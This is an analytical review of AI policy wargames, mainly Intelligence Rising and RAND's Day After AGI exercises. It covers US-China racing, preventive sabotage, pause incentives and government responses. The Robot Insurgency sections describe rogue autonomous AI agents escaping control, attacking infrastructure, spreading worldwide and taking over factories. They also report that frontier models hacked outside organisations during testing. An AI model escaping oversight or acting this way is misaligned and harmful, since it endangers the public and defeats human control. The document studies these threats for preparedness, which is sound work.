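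### Why an earlier pause is easier

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games frequently went better when players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services. The pause gave teams time to check that their systems were safe and often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the finding that nobody waited, because the two decisions come at different points in the game.

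A pause before RTAI exists can apply to every team. No team has to give up a finished system, and researchers can work on safety in the meantime. To delay deployment, the leading team has to hold back alone for a whole turn while its rivals try to catch up, steal the system or attack.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A team believes its system has a 70% chance of being safe now and would have a 90% chance after one more turn of safety research. It also believes that if it waits, a rival has a 50% chance of deploying first, with a system that also has a 70% chance of being safe. If the team sees a rival's victory as worthless, deploying now gives it a 70% chance of a good outcome, and waiting gives it only 45% (half of 90%). So it deploys and accepts a 30% chance of catastrophe.

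The answer changes if the team thinks a safe victory for the rival would be 80% as good as its own. Waiting is then worth 0.45 + (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.73, slightly more than the 0.70 from deploying now. If every team has agreed to pause and keeps its word, no rival can deploy first, so the choice is between a 90% chance of a safe victory by waiting and a 70% chance by deploying now. The same players, with the same attitude to risk, could therefore sensibly support an early pause and still refuse to wait at the end.

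That explains how both findings can be true, but it doesn't prove that the pauses caused the better endings. Teams that agreed on a pause were probably already cooperating well, and might have done better than average without it. Under the game's rules, safety research also improves the final roll, so a pause used for that research raises the players' chances of a good ending. The facilitators consider such caution "perhaps less realistic".

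### China's caution and guarantees of autonomy

Players who played the Chinese government were at least as careful about AI safety as those who played the American one. They assigned researchers to safety or had Tencent do it, and they raised the subject with American companies. The facilitators found these players more predictable than the American teams, and both governments more responsible than the companies. In games that China won, its players had often reduced the risks from AI as far as they could.

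The rules helped the Chinese team follow one plan for the whole game, because it faced no elections and had a company that usually did as it was asked. The players are a bigger problem than the rules for applying this finding to the real China. Most came from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable playing Western roles, although the facilitators aren't sure that comfort made anyone more accurate. If a group of students in London imagines a cautious leadership in Beijing, we learn how the students see that leadership but little about how it would act.

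Although the Chinese teams were cautious about AI, China was the state more likely to respond with an attack when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on these games to argue what a workable agreement would have to contain. They expect RTAI to give its first owner a decisive advantage over other states, or at least appear to. They also expect the system to spread its owner's values, Chinese if China wins and Western if the United States does. A state in second place may therefore see its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence, even if the system is perfectly safe, and feel justified in attacking before it is too late. The facilitators often saw strong, careful safety work come to nothing in this way.

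The three facilitators propose a treaty as a remedy, signed before anyone has RTAI, to guarantee that democratic and non-democratic states will keep their autonomy whoever gets there first. They live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, but over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms. They reason that the West would be far better off losing the race but keeping its autonomy than it would be after a global catastrophe.

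In the invented example above, a guarantee would make a rival's victory more valuable to the team. With those numbers, waiting is better if the team thinks a safe victory for the rival is at least 71% as good as its own. A believable promise that the losers could go on governing themselves might raise the value that far, and would give the runner-up less reason to attack.

If China promised to let Western states build their own RTAI, it would be hard to convince them that it would keep the promise once it had a decisive advantage. The facilitators suggest that the parties would have to build technical safeguards into their AI systems and let each other check that these were in place. Each side would have to open its most sensitive military technology to a rival, which the facilitators say has no precedent.

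It is also unclear what autonomy would include. A Chinese system might come with censorship and surveillance of individuals. If Western states had to use it because China wouldn't let them build their own, they might keep their governments and still lose much of what they wanted to protect. The United States could put China in a similar position. Some governments might refuse to sign, because such a guarantee would require them to give up existing ambitions. The facilitators mention Russia's attempts to annex its neighbours' land, China's claim to Taiwan, and the conflict between the two Koreas.

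A treaty's guarantee of autonomy also wouldn't help if the runner-up believed its rival was about to release an unsafe system, because it would still have grounds to attack. It would need evidence that the system is safe, which calls for inspections of the rival's safety work.

The games support the facilitators' diagnosis better than their remedy, the autonomy guarantee. The facilitators saw runners-up attack in quite a few games, but they don't compare games that had a guarantee with games that didn't, and players reached so few agreements of any kind that there may not have been enough cases to compare. A facilitator could test the remedy fairly easily by running the same late-game position many times, with the guarantee in half of the runs, and counting how often the runner-up attacks. It would be worth having Chinese players in some of those runs.

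## RAND's games about a race with China

RAND already does part of what such a test would require, because it runs the same crisis several times with different players. Its "Day After AGI" games also have no victory conditions, so nobody scores points for racing. But all the players advise the American president, and nobody plays China. We can therefore learn from these games how American officials and experts argue about a Chinese AI programme, but not how the Chinese government would respond to their decisions.

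### The Day After format

The fullest description is in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on Robot Insurgency, a scenario about AI that escapes control. Ten to sixteen people play for two hours, usually as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do.

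Each game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert returns with news that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse but sometimes just in an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what somebody could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

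RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' advice doesn't determine what happens next. If they tell the president to sabotage a Chinese data centre, they never learn whether the sabotage worked or how Beijing retaliated. RAND calls these games tabletop exercises, but by Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definitions they are closer to decision games. One advantage of writing the turns in advance is that a facilitator's rulings can't distort the outcome, which they could in Intelligence Rising. RAND's staff still influence the game when they write the scenario and the options.

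The scenarios begin 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much the same as today unless told otherwise. This makes the crisis easier to imagine, but it also affects the findings, because players who have to assume that the government hasn't fixed its present weaknesses will naturally conclude that it isn't ready for AGI.

Smith and colleagues simulate crises because they think the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for the US government to deal with them mainly through policies made beforehand. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents, and they want contingency plans to be ready. For each scenario, they therefore ask which issues the players had to judge, what information the players wanted, which capabilities they wished they had, and which "playbooks", or detailed response plans, somebody should write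 now.

Rich Girven, who works on the games at RAND, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A game can produce a useful list of missing capabilities even if real officials would behave differently from the players. But a game designed for that purpose is weaker evidence about how likely a real government is to race.

Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their office but needn't imitate anyone who has held it, and they have no opponent to beat. Their advice therefore probably reflects their own views on what the United States should do more closely than a typical move in Intelligence Rising reflects its player's views. The role still has some influence, since someone playing the defence secretary may argue for a military option because that seems to be the job.

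### Who plays, and what RAND writes down

According to Girven, by October 2025 his team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players per run. RAND now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a single scenario about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants.

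Adding up the game totals from different reports would count some games twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on economic and societal impacts and on loss of control each cover 26 games. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and the periods they cover overlap.

The format needs no preparation and takes two hours, about half as long as a full game of Intelligence Rising, which makes it much easier to get senior people to attend. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that RAND Europe has since used it with senior officials in three countries.

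Even so, many of the players are analysts. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 participants in the four runs of Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run consisted of eleven officials, and another of one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Each counts as one run, although former deputy secretaries may well give different advice from junior researchers.

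RAND first invited officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. It deliberately mixed technical experts with people who had no technical background. This probably brought in a wider range of views than Intelligence Rising had, but someone who agrees to spend two hours on a game about AGI is still more likely than the average official to take the subject seriously.

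Donors who support work on risks from advanced AI, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, helped fund the Robot Insurgency games. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

A note-taker records each discussion, listening for the issues, capabilities and playbooks that interest RAND, and for needs that the players seem to imply but don't state. Analysts who watched the game then use the notes to decide which judgements mattered most to the players' advice. A statement in one of these reports that players "needed" a certain capability may therefore be partly the analysts' interpretation.

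The reports summarise discussions and don't count votes. Smith and colleagues sometimes mention how many runs a point came up in, for example that players in two of the four discussed public reaction, but not how many players agreed with it. Six runs with 10 to 16 players each would involve 60 to 96 people, so in a claim about willingness to race, "participants recommended" could describe five of them or nearly all.

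RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between runs to sharpen the discussion. That is sensible if the purpose is to collect ideas, but it makes groups harder to compare. Smith and colleagues intend to look for trends once they have enough runs of a single scenario, and to use those trends to judge which policies are best.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report RAND published from the series, describes six runs of a scenario about a race, called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company whose system has crossed a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI asks the US government for direct support.

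The players had reason to doubt both pieces of news. A government can decide to build something in a year and still fail, and a company that wants help has a good reason to exaggerate what it has built. The players recognised that their advice depended on technical claims they would have to judge for themselves. They wanted the government to understand American and foreign frontier AI much better, and to have a framework for working with the companies before the technology became more powerful.

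The same demand came up in later games. After its 26 games on economic disruption, which ran until May 2026, RAND recommended that the government learn to evaluate advanced AI systems independently instead of relying on what companies report about their own products. The repetition across scenarios is some evidence for the recommendation, but weaker evidence than if separate researchers had reached it, because RAND asks about missing capabilities in every game.

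The players also debated what was holding AI companies back, since this affects both how seriously to take China's deadline and how to help an American company. An investment of $200 billion could bring AGI much closer if the main obstacle is money, but it might achieve little in 12 months if the obstacle is electricity, data or a missing idea. Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these would speed up American AI development.

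#### Three judgements that divided the players

Players differed over how large a first-mover advantage AGI would bring. A defence secretary, for example, might think that AGI will automate AI research, so that the leading country pulls further ahead every month. Second place could then be permanent, and almost any measure that prevents it would be worth considering. A commerce secretary who read the same intelligence report might think AGI will be an extremely useful product that rivals can copy within a year, in which case a year's lead would hardly justify a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival.

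Predd and colleagues found in the discussions that players' beliefs about first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI development but could make relations with China less stable.

Players' beliefs about how much time the government had also mattered, and these depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who means a system that passes a demanding set of tests may expect it to take months or years to change the balance of power, while someone who means a system that can rapidly improve itself may think the government has only weeks. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

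This is worrying because the usual procedures give agencies time to discover that a company has exaggerated or that an intelligence report is wrong. The players most convinced of the danger of delay were proposing to weaken the checks that could show whether the danger was real. Those checks would also help test whether the first-mover advantage is as large as these players think. They might reply that a careful answer is useless if it arrives after China has won, but that is true only if the advantage is that large.

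The third division was about threats to humanity. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about these threats recommended accelerating American AI or acting against Chinese AI. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals, for long-term human security.

These judgements can give the same player reasons for opposite choices. A player may believe both that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the other and that AGI might kill everyone. The American player in the online game of Intelligence Rising was in roughly this position when he backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI because the alternative seemed to be a Chinese victory. Predd and colleagues don't say how many of their players held both beliefs, or which belief those players acted on when the two conflicted.

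Better information would help with some of this disagreement. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI breakthrough gives a durable advantage. Tests could show what the system can do now, but not whether a rival will steal or copy it next year, so some uncertainty about first-mover advantage would remain. Tests also couldn't settle how much extra risk to humanity is acceptable in exchange for staying ahead of China, because that is partly a question of values.

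#### What each side would have to defend

Jim Mitre, a RAND vice-president, had described a similar dilemma in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview published by RAND. Some people have called for an American "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Mitre says this would make sense if keeping the lead were the only aim, but it might spur China to race and make the world less stable. He says a moratorium until people are certain they can control AGI would reduce the danger of a rogue system, but China or another country might use the time to get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. He concludes that a strategy shouldn't concentrate too much on any one problem.

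Mitre had set out these problems in a paper with Joel Predd, who is also the first author of the report on Two Moonshots. This doesn't mean that RAND told the players what to say, but the people running the game knew what sort of disagreement to look for and had written a scenario that was likely to produce it.

The scenario opens with China already committed to a crash programme, so supporters of an entente had to argue for an agreement with a government that had just chosen to race. Some players might have been more willing to cooperate if the first piece of news had been a Chinese offer of talks. But an entente was also easy to recommend, because the game had no Chinese player who could reject the terms or sign them and cheat, as players often did in Intelligence Rising. Acceleration was easier to recommend for a similar reason, since no Chinese player could speed up in response.

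RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests what an entente might build on. It starts from the premise that both countries want to avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding, and that neither can deal alone with every way other people might misuse AGI. For example, a terrorist group that used AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction would threaten both. The American and Chinese leaders also set a modest precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

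But an agreement on nuclear decisions requires much less of the two countries than the players' entente would. It leaves both free to develop AI as fast as they can, whereas some players were ready to give up an advantage in AI itself. RAND's researchers expect the countries to keep competing while they cooperate on particular issues, and they think even this will take deliberate diplomacy.

### Cyber Surprise

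China has only a plan in Two Moonshots but a working system in Cyber Surprise. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentary in the American newsletter *Faster, Please!*, summarises RAND's report on six runs from 2025. RAND analysts and outside experts again played the Principals Committee, in some cases with former senior national security officials.

American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse software, write it and fix its security flaws. Spies often enter foreign networks through unfixed flaws. As LING MAO comes online, these flaws disappear from Chinese systems at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose its longstanding access.

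Over the following week, a wave of cyberattacks hits American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan also suffers crippling disruption as a major typhoon approaches, threatening its communications and semiconductor production. The evidence points towards Beijing but doesn't prove that it is responsible. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, an AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

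Many players wanted to respond aggressively, by sabotaging LING MAO or by exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it was gone. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. That wouldn't slow China down, but it might let the United States use the same abilities and find out how dangerous they are.

Several players described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which could justify taking risks despite possible retaliation. The main danger they were accepting was a confrontation with China, not an AI catastrophe.

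#### Why lost access is a reason to hurry

Some invented numbers illustrate the logic of "use it or lose it". Suppose the players think there is a 50% chance that LING MAO will give China lasting superiority, which they count as a loss of 100. Sabotage would have a 60% chance of preventing this, but Chinese retaliation would add a loss of 20 whether or not the sabotage worked. The expected net benefit of acting now is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 10, so it looks slightly better than doing nothing.

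If American access were secure, it would be better still to wait a month to find out whether LING MAO is so powerful. The United States would then attack only if the threat was real, so waiting would be worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 20) = 20. But if the chance of successful sabotage fell to 10% during that month, attacking a real threat would prevent an expected loss of only 10, for a net value of 10 − 20 = −10. The United States would then not attack at all, and waiting would be worth 0. The players should therefore attack at once, although there is an even chance that the system poses no such threat.

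In this example, the players hurry when access is disappearing because they are about to lose the option of acting later. They are no more hawkish than when access is secure, and no more certain about LING MAO. The conclusion depends heavily on the harm assigned to retaliation. If it is 40 instead of 20, acting immediately is worth −10, and the players should leave LING MAO alone.

#### Uncertainty about the attacker

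The players knew that they lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and how far comparable American models had progressed. A committee that doesn't know what American companies have built can't tell whether China is ahead, and might risk a war to remove an advantage that doesn't exist.

They also couldn't establish who had launched the attacks. This matters more for retaliation than for the argument about disappearing access. If a third party was responsible, sabotage in retaliation would be an unprovoked attack on China. The argument about access would apply even if nobody had attacked the United States, because LING MAO threatens American intelligence by fixing flaws in Chinese software.

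From Beijing's perspective, LING MAO first improves China's defences. International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The American players had grounds for concern, because a system that is good at finding flaws can help an attacker as well as a defender. But if China saw its new defences provoke sabotage, it might well conclude that the United States had been planning to attack all along.

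If the AI had escaped its operators, the two governments might need each other's help. In Robot Insurgency, players thought they could not both confront China and work with it to contain a rogue AI. The sabotage option in Cyber Surprise could also rule out cooperation, since it would be difficult to ask Beijing for help containing a system just after attacking one of its most valuable AI projects.

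The commentary describes the aggressive advice in more detail than the doubts about it. It says that "many" players wanted aggressive countermeasures and "several" made the "use it or lose it" argument, but it doesn't report what the players who disagreed proposed. When players complained about poor intelligence, they may have been arguing for restraint or only asking for better intelligence before the next crisis. They repeatedly asked for plans to protect infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies, which cautious and aggressive players could both support. The six runs therefore show that some well-informed people would consider sabotage or theft in this position, but not how strong the opposition was.

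Many players of Cyber Surprise recommended sabotage, even though the game had no victory conditions that encouraged it. So the attacks on leading teams in Intelligence Rising, where the victory conditions did encourage them, probably weren't due only to the scoring. But the players of Cyber Surprise didn't have to live with the consequences of an attack, and a real committee would know that it might have to.

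### Playing against China without a Chinese player

In all of these games, China's moves come from a script. This gives every group the same crisis, but the players have to guess how China will respond to their advice. In the invented example above, a loss of 20 from retaliation favours sabotage and a loss of 40 favours restraint. A live opponent would at least make the players deal with a response they hadn't chosen.

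Intelligence Rising relied mostly on Western players, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has used an AI agent called Red Kraken to play Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July in which members of both parties from two U.S. House committees played Washington against the agent. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

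Such an opponent can surprise the players and respond to their moves, and the same agent can play against many groups. But records of past cyber operations cover only those that somebody discovered, and none took place while a country was close to AGI. The agent may therefore imitate an ordinary Chinese intrusion well but still be a poor guide to what China's leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose the race.

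Mathematical models include both sides' choices by design. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a model in which both countries sabotage each other, although both would do better by cooperating. But the result of such a model depends on the payoffs that the modeller gives each side.

### Racing and unrest at home

In another set of games, players had to deal with China and angry Americans at the same time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers seven runs of these Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, many Americans worry about AI safety and about losing their jobs to AI. China runs an information campaign to exploit these grievances, then physically attacks American AI infrastructure.

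The players struggled to work out who was responsible for an incident in time to respond. A fire at a data centre might be the work of local protesters, protesters encouraged by a foreign campaign, or foreign agents. State and local officials might have to deal with it first, with poor communication with federal agencies and little understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND concluded that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against such a fast-moving campaign.

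The players also thought that China's messages succeeded mainly because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This is plausible, but it reflects what former officials and other experts believe about their fellow citizens, since nobody in the scenario had to persuade a real audience.

If they are right, a country that races without its citizens' trust is an easy target for its rival. RAND recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, which includes credible safety commitments from AI companies and retraining for workers. This is a less familiar argument for caution, because people often think safety commitments slow the United States down and help China.

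Players in the games about economic disruption faced a similar conflict. They thought that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China could worsen instability at home, but that slowing down could mean losing economic and geopolitical ground. They found no easy answer. Societal Warfare makes the problem look even harder, because China might use the unrest from rapid adoption to weaken the United States.

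This also complicates the split in Two Moonshots. An adviser who cares only about beating China, and not about threats to humanity, might still oppose the fastest possible programme if it would put millions out of work and make a campaign of this kind more likely to succeed.

### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND has also developed games specifically about how states treat each other. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons from Tsunami, a game about AGI's effects on geopolitics. The game is about the decisions national leaders make as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies, while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The lessons cover both how nations might behave and how to design such games.

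The wider scope matters because a country doesn't gain much power just by having AGI. Its companies, armed forces and government offices also have to use it, and they may adopt it slowly or meet resistance. A country that reaches AGI six months after its rival but adopts it more quickly could catch up. Two Moonshots ends shortly after a company claims to have AGI, so its players could only guess how adoption would go, even though their views about first-mover advantage partly depended on it. RAND presents Tsunami only as a way to explore such uncertainties and "begin illuminating" them.

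Breakwater, a newer game, is about attacking a competitor's AI industry, which many players of Cyber Surprise recommended. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a study of when one competitor might do this, whether to secure its own lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The attack could be military, a cyber operation, or something else outside normal peacetime behaviour. The designers want to know what would lead a competitor to attack, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect its tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

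These questions are more specific than those in the Day After reports, and they fit the disagreement in Two Moonshots well. RAND published the game in April 2026 with observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too soon to treat the game as a test of any theory about preventive attacks.

Two days earlier, RAND had published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which treats belief in a lasting first-mover advantage as part of the danger. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make avoiding a strategic disaster its first priority, however AI develops, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. They don't present this as a way to win the race or slow it down.

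In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (September 2026), Mueller warns against assuming that whoever crosses some AGI threshold will inevitably dominate the world. A government that thinks this way may concentrate on winning and neglect how to keep the competition stable. Frelinger adds that such governments act on expectations about the future, which makes them unpredictable and easy to misunderstand. Some of their fears about AGI may be "self-induced".

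The players of Two Moonshots behaved partly as this argument predicts, since those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. But this doesn't show that the belief is false. If the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others, aggressive advice might be reasonable, and a United States that had prepared mainly to avoid disaster might get through the race safely but still end up under another country's power. The case for Rideout is strongest if nobody can know in advance how large the first-mover advantage is, because greater resilience and a lower risk of war would be valuable whether the advantage was permanent or lasted only a few months.

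## RAND's games about AI that escapes control

In RAND's games about a race, the main threat is China. The Robot Insurgency scenario casts players as American advisers facing an AI system that endangers both countries, which might give them a reason to work with Beijing. Players discussed the attack as an act of war when they thought China might be behind it, but all four groups wanted China's help once they learned that AI agents were responsible. This is some evidence of how American officials and analysts might respond once AI has escaped, but much weaker evidence of whether the same danger would have stopped them from racing beforehand.

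RAND's researchers chose to make the AI escape in their games, so the games provide no evidence about how likely an escape is. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how a loss of control might happen, but they wanted to examine it because people often describe the potential harm as very large. An escape is easier to take seriously now than when they ran the games in spring 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

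Seven of the 50 players were current or former principals, the most senior officials in RAND's count. Some represented offices they knew from experience. Others came from the departments of defence, state, commerce and the treasury, or from the intelligence agencies.

### An attack of unknown origin

The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't establish who is behind them. The committee's options include military action to deter or defeat any state that seems to be involved, and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents and limit the economic damage.

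Every group began by debating who was responsible for the attack, because their advice depended on it. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war. They would want a forceful response that also stopped China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's cooperation quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

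The United States could hardly do all of this at once. If it rushed forces towards Taiwan, it would struggle to persuade Beijing to cooperate closely on network security in the same week.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on identifying the attacker. Suppose there are only two suspects, China and a rogue AI, and the president can either mobilise against China or ask for its help:

| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
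|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | Loss of 20 | Loss of 100 |
| Ask China for help | Loss of 80 | Loss of 30 |

If the president thinks there is a 40% chance that China did it, mobilising has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68. Asking for help has an expected loss of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50, so it is the better choice unless the president puts the chance above about 54%. Two presidents with the same priorities could therefore make opposite decisions if they read the intelligence differently.

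If the president could find out who did it before choosing, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26. This is why players in every run suggested that the government invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted to know whether an AI agent had caused the damage by accident or somebody had used it deliberately.

Meanwhile, they looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. None of these would commit the United States to treating China as an enemy or a partner.

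Fear of another attack made it harder to wait for better evidence. Players said they would lean towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones, if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. Someone who would normally want solid proof before confronting China might feel unable to wait for it after 26 deaths.

### The attackers turn out to be AI agents

A week later in the scenario, the committee meets again. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and the agents don't communicate.

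All four groups now considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital. They thought it would take too long to arrange during the crisis, so they wanted plans for it in advance. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments could use to become familiar with the danger before a crisis and to coordinate a response once one began.

The report has less detail about allies. Players expected to coordinate with international partners on a large scale. They also wanted to find out who had built or owned the agents, partly so they could rally other countries against whoever was responsible. The agents' origin could also affect cooperation with China. If they came from a Chinese laboratory, some players might want to punish China just when they needed its help. If they came from an American one, Beijing might suspect that the US was using the escape story to cover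 up an attack.

Players still saw China as a rival. They were very worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this while the United States was dealing with the cyberattack. A president who followed all their advice might both ask Beijing for help and warn it against aggression. That isn't necessarily contradictory, because two governments can work together to contain an AI without trusting each other about Taiwan.

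Much of the shift towards cooperation comes from the information players are given in the script. In the numerical example, this information corresponds to cutting the chance that China was responsible from 40% to zero. Asking for help then becomes the obvious choice, even for a president who is as suspicious of China as before.

The script also makes changing course easier than it would be in reality. A group can recommend military action against China in the first turn, but the second turn still starts as RAND wrote it, with no American forces moving into position. In a real crisis, Beijing would have had a week to react to the mobilisation before the United States asked for help. Chinese officials might refuse to help, or insist that the forces leave first.

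#### Fighting an AI with AI

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players said current capabilities were inadequate for responding to an attack like the one in the game. An effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was behind the attack, because the agents had already spread so far.

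Players also wanted to understand the AI's motives and "psychology" so they could communicate with it. Negotiation might be possible if the agents were pursuing a goal that people could satisfy or change, but it would waste time if they were just copying themselves wherever they could.

All this would make the government depend heavily on AI companies. Players noted that most people with the necessary expertise work in the private sector, and that the companies might have better tools than the government. Some wanted the government to build its own team to analyse AI systems quickly, while others preferred an arrangement for bringing in the companies at short notice. Both groups hoped to capture and study copies of the AI. The government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks, because it couldn't see most of what the agents were doing.

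In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. Although the escape threatened economies and armies around the world, they wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during such an attack, so that new defences could be ready soon. Their reasoning makes sense if defensive AI is reliable, but a government that hurriedly deploys an unreliable system may give the agents another system to take over, or lose control of the new one as well.

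One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a secure way to talk to companies and other governments. A back channel to Beijing could have the same problem if it ran over ordinary networks, and each side would have to be sure it was talking to people and not the AI.

### Shutting systems down

Players in all four runs were willing to shut down potentially infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack. Their doubts were mostly about whether the United States could do it. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down such systems and asked whether a coordinated shutdown on that scale was feasible.

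A targeted shutdown requires knowing which machines are in use, where they are and which ones the AI can control. The players didn't have this information, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors to decide what to protect first. The list is only a starting point, because an official who knows that energy is a critical sector still doesn't know which power station to disconnect.

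A general shutdown could disable far more machines than a targeted one. If a city has 10,000 connected machines and the AI controls 200 of them, switching everything off would also disable 9,800 healthy machines, some of which may be pumping water or supporting hospital patients. If officials switch off only the machines they know are infected, most of the healthy ones keep running, but any infected machine they miss could start the problem again.

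The government would need help from the companies that make, sell and operate these robots. Many of the robots may be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad. A foreign manufacturer might have to decide within hours whether to agree to an American request to disable its products.

Some players proposed shutdown switches built physically into the machines, because an AI that had compromised a machine might also block a command sent over the network. Smith and colleagues say the government might also need manual backups. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis discussed security and civil rights concerns about putting switches in so many products. An attacker might use the switches to cause the shutdown the government feared, or a government might use them against its own citizens.

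Players expected their emergency measures to have significant social and economic side effects, but they didn't know how large and asked for estimates. So the games don't show how much damage players would accept to contain the AI. In the second turn, players discussed restoring finance, food and healthcare from backup systems, since the agents might have damaged the existing systems beyond easy recovery. A shutdown might mean a difficult few days if the backups were reliable, but otherwise it could cause many of the harms that players were trying to prevent.

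Two groups also considered what ordinary people might do. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their response. In the second, some argued that the threat was large enough to justify something like civil defence, in which citizens might even destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would have to communicate clearly with the public either way.

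### The 26 later games

RAND has since brought together observations from 26 games it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. None of the games used Robot Insurgency.

The report on these games treats loss of control more broadly than Robot Insurgency does. It covers preparations for a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". A government could lose much of its control over events even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, for instance if a foreign state owned the most powerful one. In Cyber Surprise, an escaped AI is only one possible explanation for the attacks, and players must also plan for deliberate Chinese aggression.

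If players in the 26 games want the same capability whether they face an energy crisis, a Chinese AI system or unrest at home, it is probably worth having whatever form the crisis takes. But a pattern across such different crises can't show how people respond to a rogue AI in particular, which is the question Robot Insurgency raises. A finding about cooperation would also be hard to interpret, since asking China to help contain an AI is very different from asking it to stop using one.

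Some of the games about European energy probably also appear in RAND's report on its European games, which covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios from October 2025 to February 2026. RAND's report on economic and societal impacts also covers the Business and Civil Society scenario. The players in that report came from the United States, Europe and Asia. They were a wider mix than in Robot Insurgency and included business and civil-society leaders as well as former officials and researchers.

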